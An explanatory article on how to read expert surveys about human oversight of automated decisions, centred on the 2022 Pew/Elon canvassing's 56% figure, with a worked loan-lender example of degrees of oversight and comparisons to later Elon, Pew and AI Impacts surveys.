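# Expert forecasts of human oversight of automated decision-making

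## What does it mean for a person to oversee an automated decision?

Human oversight here means a person's ability to understand, question, change or stop a decision that software makes or shapes, such as who gets a loan, a visa, a job interview or a welfare payment. Since 2006, surveys have asked technology experts how much of that ability people will keep. In the best-known survey, run in 2022, 56% of the experts who responded expected that by 2035 developers would not be building automated systems to let people easily control most of the decisions that concern them. That figure is hard to interpret without defining "automated decision" and "control."

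### Automated decision systems

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person or an operation. It can be very simple. A bank might use a few lines of code to refuse any applicant whose loan repayments would exceed 40% of monthly income. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *What is ADM?* that automated decision-making (ADM) systems need not involve AI or complex algorithms.

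AI agents are far more elaborate programs, typically running on the large language models behind chatbots, that carry out a task in many steps and choose the steps themselves. A lender could tell an agent to settle a loan application that lacks documents. The agent might then read the file, ask the applicant for payslips, compare them with bank statements, request a credit history, work out an affordable sum, draft a contract and pay out the money. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that because nobody programs such a sequence, developers cannot list every possible course of action and failure in advance, and that a person who reads only the final output will miss errors.

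Regulators differ on which systems count as automated decision-making. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds federal departments, covers "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes a system that only produces a score for an officer to consult, but not a program that applies an age limit of 18 from a regulation, because that program replaces no judgment. California's rule, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, is narrower and covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rule no longer mentions AI. When a commenter worried that companies would avoid the rule by calling their algorithms "AI", the state's privacy agency, the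 CPPA, replied that the definition covers any technology.

UK law also treats a decision as automated when it involves no "meaningful human involvement". But if a business chooses which payment cards to accept and software applies the list, the ICO regards the decision as the business's own, according to its draft guidance on UK data protection law, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). By that reasoning, the 40% rule is arguably a human decision that a computer carries out. The broader definition is more useful for questions of oversight because no person looked at the applicant, even though a person chose the 40%.

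Statistics on automated decision-making depend heavily on how it is defined. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment, reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data used automated decision-making in 2024, and 10% of large ones. It also reports that 55% of AI applications in UK finance involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous. With so few fully autonomous uses, the finance figure is very unlikely to be based on the strict legal definition.

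### Five degrees of oversight

An imaginary lender receives 1,000 loan applications a day, and its staff work eight-hour days. All figures about the lender are illustrative. It could arrange oversight in any of five ways.

| Degree of oversight | Who sees what, and when | Files a person opens before the decision takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides with machine advice | Forty-two officers read about 24 full files each, at 20 minutes a file, with the software's score beside the payslips. The officer decides. | 1,000 |
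| Case-by-case approval | The software proposes "lend" or "refuse". Five officers see 200 proposals each, at two minutes apiece. No applicant hears anything until an officer accepts or changes the proposal. | 1,000 |
| Supervision with power to intervene | The software decides, then holds each answer for an hour. One supervisor watches running totals, opens the 30 files that trigger an alert, and can cancel an answer or halt the system. | 30 |
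| Review after a complaint or by sampling | Answers go out in seconds. Next morning an auditor reads 20 files picked at random. Within the week a reviewer reads the files of eight applicants who complained. | 0 (28 afterwards) |
| No review | Answers go out in seconds and complaints get an automatic reply. The board sees monthly totals of loans and defaults, but no file. | 0 |

Officers open every file whether they decide with machine advice or only approve the software's decision, but deciding takes them about 333 hours a day and approving about 33. An officer who decides can also form a view from the payslips before looking at the score, while one who approves sees the software's answer first. Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence that people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before making up their own minds.

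Approving automated decisions and supervising them are different kinds of role. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approver to a gate and the supervisor to a switch. When the human is away, loan applications that need case-by-case approval pile up, whereas a system under supervision keeps issuing loans. An influential scale of automation from 2000 puts the two on neighbouring levels (at level five the computer acts if the human approves, at level six the human has a limited time to veto), which makes supervision look only slightly more automated than approval. Baum and Laux think the most important break on the scale lies between these two levels, and that the scale fails to mark it.

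The supervisor's power over any single loan depends on the one-hour hold. On Baum and Laux's account, the delay can be any length so long as a person can step in before the decision takes effect, so a lender that released its answers only after an overnight check would still be supervising. Once answers go out in seconds, the auditor's random sample can lead to better software for later applicants but does not help those already refused. A complaint can overturn a refusal, though perhaps after the applicant has lost the car she meant to buy. Complaints also come from a skewed group, because people who received loans they cannot afford are unlikely to complain. Of the two methods, only the random sample is likely to find those mistakes.

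Oversight is usually described in terms of loops. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, and a human "on the loop" supervises. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives, reviews aggregate performance, and learns of harm to individuals late. The lender's board is in roughly that position. Oversight is minimal when no person examines most individual decisions and intervention is rare or comes only afterwards. This includes no review, after-the-event review, and supervision in which the supervisor opens only 30 files in 1,000.

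The ICO's draft guidance describes a bank whose algorithm sets credit limits, where no human looks at a case unless the customer challenges the outcome. It concludes that the decision lacks meaningful human involvement. Spot checks don't change this, because some decisions are never checked. By the same reasoning, the 970 applications the supervisor never opens seem to be solely automated decisions too, however alert she is.

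A sensible lender would probably use different degrees of oversight for different loans. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the degree to the stakes, with individual approval for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. The same firm might therefore have a person approve each large loan but only supervise decisions on small ones, so a single label would not describe all of its oversight.

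AI agents make the scheme even harder to carry out. If the lender's agent takes 40 steps per application, it takes 40,000 actions a day. At two minutes each, the lender would need about 167 officers to approve them, four times as many as it took to decide every case by hand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action in a long task "impossible by construction". People can still approve selected actions, such as those that move money, and many agents do stop to ask permission. But Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

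People can also set limits beforehand (no loan above a certain sum, no contact with the applicant's employer), inspect what the agent did, and revise the limits. Baum and Laux count this as a form of corrective control. The ICO does not accept that designing a system amounts to involvement in its decisions, since design comes long before any decision about a particular person. The two positions are compatible because limits like these can govern a whole class of decisions without anyone looking at an individual one.

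### Whose control?

"Human control" can mean control by any of four parties, and the loan applicant is the easiest to overlook. She has some control if she can find out that software refused her, learn why, give her side and have a person review the decision. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) treats these as safeguards that organisations must provide under UK law.

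The operator, here the lender's own staff, has control if officers can change or stop decisions in their daily work. The organisation that designs the system has control because it chooses what the software weighs and what it ignores. The designer may be a different company from the lender, so Baum and Laux, following the EU's AI Act, distinguish the "provider" who develops a system from the "deployer" who uses it. The public has control through law. Canada's directive, as it stood in April 2024, let software decide alone where the impact on people was low or moderate, required a human to make the final decision where it was high, and at the highest level required the Treasury Board's approval before the system could run.

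Control by staff, applicants and the system's designer can move in opposite directions. Suppose the lender switches from case-by-case approval to supervision, and at the same time starts giving every refused applicant a written reason and a phone number for someone with authority to lend. Staff control falls, because staff now decide 30 cases instead of 1,000. The applicant's control rises, because refused applicants previously got neither a reason nor a number. The designer's control also rises, because its scoring now settles the other 970 cases without a staff member approving each one.

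Suppose parliament requires a loan officer to sign every refusal. The public and the officers gain control, but the applicant may gain none if the officer doesn't owe her an explanation. If the software's supplier then changes how the software scores applicants without telling the lender, control shifts to the supplier, a firm the applicant has never heard of.

Much of the research literature concentrates on control inside organisations. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into a real-time layer (someone corrects single outputs), a systemic layer (developers watch for patterns and retrain the system) and a compliance layer (officers enforce rules and contracts). In their framework, people affected by the system are part of the task, not overseers. That is reasonable given that they define oversight as a job an organisation assigns to someone, but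 the 2022 survey asked about control over decisions that concern people's own lives. An expert could expect well-staffed oversight departments everywhere in 2035 and still answer that people will not have control.

### Nominal and effective oversight

Two lenders can both use case-by-case approval, where a human approves every loan, and still have very different oversight. At one, loan officers see the applicant's payslips along with the software's proposal, know what sort of applicant the software tends to misjudge, and can overrule it without asking anyone. At the other, officers see only a score and an approve button. They can agree with one click, but to disagree they have to fill in a form and call the manager, and their daily target leaves them 30 seconds per file. The second lender's oversight is nominal, which means that someone is assigned to review decisions but lacks the time,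 knowledge or authority to change outcomes.

Regulators have tried to define the difference. The ICO says a reviewer should assess every decision while it can still change, be able to influence it, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. California requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Both tests describe what a reviewer can and must do, whereas Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. A reviewer could pass either regulator's test and still catch few errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Experiments can test whether reviewers improve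 outcomes.

The five degrees do not rank arrangements by quality. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor with real power to intervene may protect people better than an approver who accepts everything without scrutiny.

*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that when a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays some role, companies have an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" without saying what the human does. Survey answers can be just as unclear. In UK government research cited in the ICO's impact assessment, 84% of organisations using AI said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. A lender that approves each loan individually and one that reads 20 files the next morning could both fairly say they check outputs.

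*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column that ran in The Straits Times, concludes that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than having no human control. It cites the scholar Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone", which means that the human in an automated system can end up absorbing the blame when the system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The officer with the green button would be held responsible for loans he had no way to assess. The column's conclusion seems right at least where the illusion stops anyone from adding a safeguard that works.

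### Opinions and probability forecasts

An expert who says in a survey that people will not control most decisions in 2035 is giving an opinion. Nobody can mark it right or wrong without first deciding whose control it refers to, over which decisions, and how much control is enough. A probability forecast is a stated chance that a defined event will happen by a set date, such as a 70% chance that by the end of 2035 most UK consumer-loan refusals will take effect without a person opening them first. When the date arrives, someone can check whether the event happened and score the forecaster.

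The 56% from 2022 is a share of respondents and doesn't measure how likely each of them thought the outcome was. Some may have been nearly certain and others barely leaning. The survey was also opt-in and limited to invited experts, so its percentages describe those who chose to answer and can't be generalized to all experts.

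## What did experts say in 2022 about human control by 2035?

The 56% figure comes from an online canvassing, as its organisers call it. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organisation, and Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center ran it between 29 June and 8 August 2022, as the fifteenth in a series on the future of the internet. Anderson and Rainie (2023) reported in *The Future of Human Agency* that 540 people responded and were "split" over how much control people will keep.

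### The question and the vote

Respondents first read a preamble in which the organisers described people as "outsourcing some decision-making and autonomy to digital tools". The organisers wrote that some worry humans will give technology control over nearly everything, including life-and-death decisions, while others argue that designers will allow more human input.

Respondents were asked whether, by 2035, "smart machines, bots and systems powered by artificial intelligence" would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most of the "tech-aided decision-making that is relevant to their lives". They had to choose yes or no, and could not answer "don't know" or "it depends" or give a probability.

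The result was 56% no and 44% yes. If all 540 voted, that is about 302 people against 238, and 32 people changing sides would have produced a tie. (The methods page of Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* is a little inconsistent here. In one place the 540 are people who answered at least one question, and in another they are the respondents to the yes-no question.)

After voting, respondents could write an explanation, and 342 did. The vote was about "most" decisions, but the follow-up question was why humans will or won't control "important decision-making" in 2035. Someone could reasonably expect people to control most decisions but not the important ones, or the reverse, so the written answers don't always explain the votes.

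Anderson and Rainie drew six themes from these answers, three from each side. The "no" voters made these points:

- Powerful companies and governments run the dominant tools and have little incentive to give individuals more control over them.
- People value convenience and will go on letting systems they can't inspect decide for them, even when they have the option of taking control.
- AI systems are too complex, too costly and too quick to change for ordinary users to assert themselves, and some are opaque even to their makers.

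The "yes" voters made these:

- Humans have usually turned new tools to most people's benefit, and regulation, design ethics, social norms and digital literacy will catch up with AI too.
- Companies will protect their customers' control because customers will demand it and competitors will offer it.
- The future will bring both more and less control, depending on who owns a system, where it runs and what it is for.

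The last of these is hardly an argument for "yes". Anderson and Rainie note that quite a few people who voted "no" also expected the digital future to be very unequal. They call the six themes the most common but give no counts, so a reader can't tell whether 30 people or 130 held a given view. The themes also don't cover the 198 or so people who voted without writing anything.

### Who answered

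Pew and Elon emailed more than 10,000 people. Many were on lists the two organisations had built during earlier studies, including a 2003 study of people who had made predictions about the internet between 1990 and 1995. The organisers also approached government bodies, technology companies, think tanks and civil society groups, and invited both professors and graduate students from university departments. They describe the group as "experts and members of the interested public", so not everyone in it was an expert.

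Of those who answered at least one demographic question, 73% said they were in North America. Of the 321 who answered the gender question, 75% identified as male. Among all respondents, 342 gave a primary area of interest. The head counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Primary area of interest | Share | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Professor or teacher | 37% | 127 |
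| Futurist or consultant | 15% | 51 |
| Research scientist | 15% | 51 |
| Advocate or activist user | 9% | 31 |
| Other | 8% | 27 |
| Technology developer or administrator | 7% | 24 |
| Entrepreneur or business leader | 5% | 17 |
| Pioneer or originator of the internet or online tools | 4% | 14 |

About half of these people teach or do research. Only 12%, around 41 people, develop technology or run businesses, although the question was about what developers will build. That figure probably understates the industry's presence, since the named respondents include people at Google and Microsoft who could have described themselves as researchers. Still, most of the group studies or advises on technology rather than building it, which could make them more independent or less familiar with companies' plans. The published results give only the overall vote, so they don't show whether professors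 and developers voted differently.

The tilt toward North American respondents could matter too, because several respondents thought the answer would depend on the country. Giacomo Mazzone, of the UN's disaster-risk office, expected progress only in places whose rules rest on human rights, and thought the United States would probably not be among them. Jill Walker Rettberg, a professor of digital culture in Norway, contrasted heavily regulated surveillance technology in Europe with its rapid spread in the US. An American and a Norwegian who agreed about conditions in both countries could still give different answers if each was thinking of their own.

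### Why the canvassing has no response rate

The survey's true response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the link. The organisers encouraged invitees to share it with anyone they thought would be interested, and Pew Research Center acknowledges that this may have had a "snowball" effect. Some of the 540 respondents may never have received an invitation from Pew or Elon, so dividing 540 by the 10,000 invitees, which gives 5.4%, doesn't produce a true response rate.

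At most 5.4% of the people the organisers emailed responded. The share is lower if any of the 540 respondents came through a forwarded link.

Turnout has also varied between rounds. The canvassing behind Pew Research Center's *Visions of the Internet in 2035* likewise began with more than 10,000 invitations, and Elon University reports 862 responses to its first question. The 2022 round drew 37% fewer. Whatever the reason, the organisers did not control which invitees responded.

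### Why a margin of error does not apply

Readers are used to seeing polls with a margin of error, and one is easy to calculate here. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.56 and *n* = 540, the square root is about 0.021 and the margin is about 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points. If the 540 had been a random sample of the world's technology experts, one could say with some confidence that between 52% and 60% of them would have voted "no". That whole range is above half, so "most experts" would be a fair summary.

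However, the formula covers only the error from random sampling, in which every member of a known population has a known chance of selection. No list of the world's technology experts exists, and the respondents selected themselves. Pew says the results are "not projectable" to anyone other than the people who answered.

Self-selection could easily have produced the whole gap between the two sides. Suppose, for illustration, that the organisers emailed 10,000 people who were evenly divided on the question, and that all 540 replies came from this group. The 302 "no" votes would then be a 6.0% response rate among the 5,000 people on the "no" side, and the 238 "yes" votes a 4.8% rate among the other 5,000. A difference in response rates of little more than one percentage point would turn an even split into 56% to 44%.

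If 60% of the invitees had leaned "yes", the "no" side would have had to reply at nearly twice the rate of the "yes" side (7.6% against 4.0%). A difference that large seems less likely than a smaller one, but it is possible in a survey about losing control to machines, since people who are worried about a subject are often the ones who want to write about it. The true share of "no" opinions could also have been well above 56%. There is no evidence about the direction of any bias.

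More respondents wouldn't have solved the problem. With 5,400 answers, the formula would give a seemingly precise margin of error of 1.3 points, but worried people could still have been more likely to respond than others.

### What a "no" vote means

The question was whether, by 2035, developers will design AI systems that let people easily control most decisions affecting their lives. Respondents could vote "no" because they doubted that control would be easy, that it would cover most decisions, or that the people affected would have it. The 56% of the 540 respondents who voted "no" were therefore not necessarily predicting an absence of human oversight.

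The vote and the amount of oversight can therefore come apart, as these illustrative examples show. The first two return to the imaginary lender.

| Situation in 2035 | Vote it favours, read literally | Who can change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A loan officer accepts or rejects each proposal from the software. The applicant has no say. | No | The officer |
| An applicant can appeal against a refusal, but an appeal takes three months. | No, because control isn't easy | A reviewer, after the event |
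| Software runs the heating, and the resident can override it with one button. | Yes | The resident |
| An app has clear settings for what its software may decide, and almost nobody opens them. | Yes, because the question is about design | Users in principle, few in practice |

Respondents ran into these problems themselves, and some objected in their written answers.

One difficulty in interpreting the answers was the word "designed" in the survey question. An anonymous research scientist who works on human-machine systems expected designers to allow people control, but thought people often wouldn't understand how to use it or wouldn't bother. Read literally, this answer is a "yes", but Anderson and Rainie print it in the chapter on the "no" themes. Mark Crowley, a computer engineer at the University of Waterloo, thought it entirely possible that technology would allow meaningful human input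 and veto by 2035, but had no confidence that the people who make or pay for the tools would build them that way.

Ebenezer Baldwin Bowles, an activist and blogger, was troubled by the word "easily" in the question. He said humans might well be in control but would not find it easy, and he asked readers to imagine a non-expert trying to deal with government agencies, banks and medical providers online. If he's right, a "no" answer may reflect bad interfaces more than machines taking over.

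The word "most" could refer to the number of decisions or to their importance. Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a communication scholar at Bar-Ilan University, expected people to have personal AI assistants that follow their own values, while AI systems run public policy without human control. Because a person makes many small choices for every public policy that affects her, his forecast favours "yes" if every decision counts equally, even though it describes a far greater transfer of power than most of the "no" answers do. It favours "no" if decisions are weighted by importance.

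Two experts' views are hard to classify as yes or no because they depend on which humans are meant. Cindy Cohn, executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expected some people to control important decisions for themselves and marginalised people to have little control. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought the issue in 2035 would be "which humans are in control", as it already was in 2022.

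A few respondents rejected the choice. Steven Miller, a former professor of information systems in Singapore, wrote that both kinds of design were already happening and would happen at scale. Brad Templeton, an internet pioneer, answered "both". Calton Pu of Georgia Tech complained that the organisers had reduced a complex question to a binary one, and suggested separating what is technically possible from what managers choose, and what producers offer from what consumers want.

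Not every expert who answered "no" meant it as a warning. Marcus Foth, an Australian professor of informatics, pointed to the state of the planet and said it would be a good thing if the humans now in control were not in control in 2035.

### Downes's three questions

The most useful criticism comes from a respondent who published his whole answer. Stephen Downes, in his blog post *The Future of Human Agency*, pointed out that the question could mean at least three things:

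1. Could there be technology that lets people stay in control?
2. Will some technology of this kind exist?
3. Will most technology be like this?

Downes, who works on digital technologies at the National Research Council of Canada, was confident about the first two. He wrote that the technology will exist, but that it is not at all clear that people will be using it.

He then sorted decisions by who makes them. When a credit agency refuses someone a large loan, he saw no reason to believe that a human could override the refusal, "or even should". Other parties also decide insurance rates, tax rates, job applications and criminal trials, and the person affected can at best influence the outcome. This was true long before AI, so a customer doesn't lose control of her insurance premium when software replaces the underwriter, though she may lose the chance to argue with someone.

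Downes thought most decisions are more like setting a thermostat. Software might choose the temperature based on the weather, the price of energy and the resident's health and finances, but the resident could still turn it up. Someone in an apartment block might not be allowed to, but that may be because of the building's rules. He expected people to keep the final say over groceries, clothes, holidays and videos.

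So far this looks like a "yes" to the question as worded, since people can override most decisions. But Downes also argued that control over a choice is worth less when someone else has selected the options. A shop's software may decide which products a customer sees and set her price based on what it estimates she'll pay. She still chooses freely, but from options that suit the vendor. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who also took part in the canvassing, made nearly the same point when he described people who have full control over which option they take but no say in which options appear.

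By the end of his answer, Downes expected "vanishingly few" decisions to need or allow human input, because companies have no incentive to give individuals control. That is hard to reconcile with the thermostat. The best explanation is probably that he expected people to keep control over the final click but lose control over everything that leads up to it. The ballot had no way to record this distinction. He doesn't say in his post which box he ticked, and a careful reader could defend either.

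Anderson and Rainie introduce his contribution with a short summary that quotes his lines about restricted choices and companies' incentives but omits his view that people will generally be able to override an autonomous agent. The summary isn't false, but it makes him sound more pessimistic than he was.

### Hoping and expecting

Respondents chose between two options, which stated only that AI systems "will" or "will not" meet the description. Yet the methods section reports that 44% "hope or expect" the better outcome, while elsewhere in the same publication Anderson and Rainie say that the 44% "agreed with the statement". These wordings differ in meaning, because someone can hope for an outcome without expecting it.

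Some written answers suggest that the looser wording is accurate. Erhardt Graeff, a researcher at Olin College of Engineering, described part of his forecast as what he hoped and believed. Mark Henderson, an emeritus professor of engineering, hoped that people could resist pressure to hand more decisions to machines. The consultant Nicholas Beale called himself optimistic, "perhaps too much so", and added that he might be much less optimistic based on present trends alone. All three comments appear in the chapter on the "yes" themes.

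This seems to recur in the series. In the earlier round, with 862 respondents, Elon University reported that 61% "either hope or expect" digital spaces to serve the public good significantly better by 2035. The organisers did not describe the more pessimistic respondents as people who "fear or expect" in either round.

If some of the 44% were only hoping, then fewer than 44% expected people to have easy control. For example, if one in five "yes" voters would have said "no" when told to put their wishes aside, the result would have been about 65% "no" to 35% "yes". The one-in-five figure is invented, and the real one can't be worked out from the published results. Some "no" voters may also have been giving a warning more than making a prediction, which would have the opposite effect.

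### Before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about three months after the canvassing closed, so when respondents answered, they had not seen the public take up a general-purpose chatbot on the scale of ChatGPT. Elon University's news release, *Imagining the Internet Center/Pew Research report*, gives slightly different fieldwork dates, ending on 22 August, which is also before the launch.

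Several experts mentioned GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and according to the news release many assumed that generative systems would be well embedded in daily life within a decade. But some of their reasoning has dated. Lenhart Schubert, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, thought 13 more years would not be enough to produce AI personal assistants that make new technology easy for everyone to use. That prediction looks much less safe now. Rich Miller, a technology executive, expected AI to remain less than fully autonomous over the next 10 to 12 years, with users feeling that they were directing it, but AI agents have arrived well within that period.

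These developments could shift the vote in either direction. Respondents who doubted that software could ever be easy to direct might switch to "yes", because people can now instruct a chatbot in plain language, while those who expected AI to remain an assistant might switch to "no". The 56% figure reflects opinion in the summer of 2022 and may not match what the same people think today.

Anderson and Rainie put the question to ChatGPT in February 2023, and it generated a "yes". They printed the answer but did not count it in the 44%.

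### What the 56% can be cited for

In an opt-in canvassing in mid-2022, 56% of 540 respondents, most of them technology specialists of some kind, said that by 2035 developers would not design AI systems to let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. This shows that a substantial number of well-informed people doubted that developers would do this, and that a substantial number disagreed with them. It does not support "most experts believe", because the canvassing did not measure the views of experts who didn't answer. It also doesn't support "a 56% chance", because the figure is the share of respondents who gave that answer, not a probability.

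The organisers themselves began dropping the qualifications in their news release. It applies the 56% to "key decision-making" instead of most decisions. For the 44%, it uses "essential decision-making" and omits the word "easily". Anyone relying on the release would reasonably conclude that a majority of experts expect machines to make the most important decisions, but the respondents did not vote on that.

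The organisers didn't intend the vote to carry so much weight. They write on the results web page, Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), that the numbers alone "do not tell the story" and that they asked the question to draw out written answers. Those answers are the better reason to cite the canvassing, because an argument about companies' incentives or customers demanding control can be checked against evidence however many respondents made it.

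## What have other surveys of experts found?

Elon University ran another canvassing in the winter of 2025–26, this time without Pew, and one of its main results was again 56%. Anderson and Rainie (2026) report in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* that the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center invited more than 4,000 experts, and 386 answered at least one question between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026. They call the canvassing "non-scientific", and as in 2022, its percentages describe only the people who replied.

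### A second 56%

Most respondents (82%) expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years, while 13% thought this was 20 to 30 years away. Asked how much of people's actions and decisions AI will "influence, guide or control" once it has advanced that far, 56% answered "most" or "nearly all", and another 24% chose nearly half.

The two results measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that expert opinion on human control hadn't changed in three and a half years.

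| | 2022 canvassing | 2025–26 canvassing |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether developers will design AI systems so that people can easily control most tech-aided decisions in their lives | How many human activities and decisions AI will influence, guide or control |
| Date | By 2035 | Whenever the respondent expects AI to be significantly more advanced |
| Who gave the 56% answer | People who voted "no" | People who said "nearly all" or "most" |
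| Respondents | 540 | 386 |

The missing date matters most for the 13%. The 56% can include both people who expect the change in 2030 and people who expect it in 2050, so that figure isn't a forecast for 2035 or any other year.

One person can also give opposite answers to the two questions. Suppose an expert expects software to suggest everyone's groceries, routes, investments and medical appointments, always with an obvious button for refusing. She would say in 2022 that people will have easy control, and in 2026 that AI will influence most decisions. Her colleague might expect AI to handle only a few decisions, such as credit and parole, with no practical way to contest them. He would choose a low share when asked how much of life AI will influence, guide or control, even though he is more worried than she is about those decisions.

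### Influence, guide or control

Survey researchers would call this question double-barrelled because it combines influence, guidance and control, which deserve separate answers. At the imaginary lender, the software influences an officer who reads an applicant's payslips with its score beside them. It guides an officer who has two minutes to accept or change its proposal. It controls the decision when answers go out in seconds and nobody opens a file. A respondent who expected any one of these arrangements to become normal could truthfully choose "most", so the 56% is compatible with every degree of oversight, from a person deciding with machine advice to no review at all.

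If all 386 people answered, the 56% is about 216 of them. The published percentage would be the same whether 200 of them had influence in mind and 16 had control, or the reverse.

Many respondents were probably thinking of something closer to control than to influence. Search rankings, news feeds and navigation apps already shape much of what people do, so anyone who took the weakest verb literally could have answered "most" about the present. Yet more than four in ten did not choose "most" or "nearly all" even for a future with much more advanced AI. The totals don't show how many of them had control in mind, and this is even harder to work out because the question lumps "activities" together with "decisions".

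The written answers tend to support the stronger reading. Anderson and Rainie say that these experts worried most about the loss of human agency, and that many expected people to accept AI's influence passively. The futurist Roger Spitz wrote that the question was "whether humans will remain involved" in decision-making at all. But Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, expected people to adapt as they had before, and thought this would be "our finest moment".

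Only 31% of respondents thought people would be more dissatisfied than satisfied with AI systems at that time, while 33% thought the reverse and 33% expected an even mixture. If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter of all respondents expected AI to be involved in most or nearly all decisions but did not expect more dissatisfaction than satisfaction. This fits with the comments about passive acceptance, but it fits equally well with a future in which the systems are good and people are right to like them.

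The 2022 and 2026 groups are not independent samples of opinion either. Stephen Downes, whose long answer to the 2022 question was hard to classify, is also quoted in 2026. Some overlap is unsurprising because the same organisers invited both groups, but it makes agreement between the rounds weaker confirmation than it looks. The use of large language models is a newer complication for the essays. Of the 197 essay writers who said whether they had used one, 26% had done so at least somewhat, and Anderson and Rainie used such models to help find themes in the answers.

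Elon's previous canvassing, published in 2025 as *Being Human in 2035*, covered separately some of the topics that the 2026 question combined. About 300 experts said whether the spread of AI would change each of a list of human traits mostly for the better or mostly for the worse by 2035. More of them expected harm than improvement to individual agency, meaning the ability to act independently in the world, while the reverse was true for decision-making and problem-solving.

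Those two results are compatible. A loan officer with a good scoring tool may make better decisions than she did alone and still have less say over them. An expert who cares about the quality of decisions and one who cares about who makes them could report opposite trends about the same lender, which is a good reason to ask about each separately.

### What AI experts want for themselves

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), Pew started from a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, found email addresses for those living in the United States, and checked that their work or research related to AI. Between August and October 2024, 1,013 of them answered. In a parallel survey, Pew questioned 5,410 US adults from a panel it recruits by drawing home addresses at random, and weighted their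 answers to match the adult population.

A margin of error therefore makes sense for the public but, as in 2022, not for the experts. The conference lists are still better than a canvassing that anyone with the link can join, because they fix in advance who counts as an expert.

Similar shares of the experts (57%) and the public (55%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Knowing how the systems work apparently doesn't leave people content with the say they have over them. But this question measured what people want, while the 2022 question measured what they predict. An expert could want more control while expecting to get it, or because she expects never to have it.

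The experts were far more optimistic about AI than the public. 56% of them thought it would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, against 17% of adults, and 76% expected it to benefit them personally, against 24% of the public. Since 57% of the experts wanted more control over AI, at least 33% must both want more control and expect to benefit, so a general dislike of AI doesn't explain the wish for control. The "no" votes of 2022 may likewise reflect more than pessimism about technology.

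Both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies.

That difference matters for the 2022 vote because few of those respondents described themselves as developers or business people. If they differed in their trust in companies as Pew's experts did, a group with more people from industry would probably have voted "no" less often. Gender may have had the opposite effect. In Pew's survey, 63% of the male experts but only 36% of the women expected AI to be good for the country, and three-quarters of those who gave their gender in 2022 were men. A group with more women might have voted "no" more often. The two effects could cancel out, and neither is certain, since trust in companies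 and optimism about AI's effect on the country are only rough guides to what someone expects developers to design.

### Two wordings, 2042 and 2098

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks mostly about what machines will be able to do and how bad the outcomes could be, and little about human review of decisions such as loan refusals. Its results are still relevant here because it has put closely related questions to different respondents in the same survey, which helps show how much the question itself affects the answer.

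The latest round of the AI Impacts survey appeared in September 2026, though the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. It received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. Researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

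Taken together, the researchers gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive by 2042. AI Impacts defines this as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In answer to a separate question, the researchers gave a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098.

The 56-year gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and for automation of every occupation is very hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks. A loan officer reads files, telephones applicants, judges whether their explanations are believable, and turns some of them down. If machines can do each of those tasks better and more cheaply than she can, they can do her job, and the same reasoning applies to surgeons and judges. Automation of every occupation should therefore become possible at about the same time as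 high-level machine intelligence. It might come earlier, since some tasks are not part of anyone's occupation.

The gap doesn't necessarily mean that any individual researcher gave contradictory answers. Some participants were asked about tasks and others about full automation of labour, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the previous round. But the gap has appeared in every round, and AI Impacts remarked that the two questions "as always" got very different answers. The gap was larger in 2023, at more than 69 years according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

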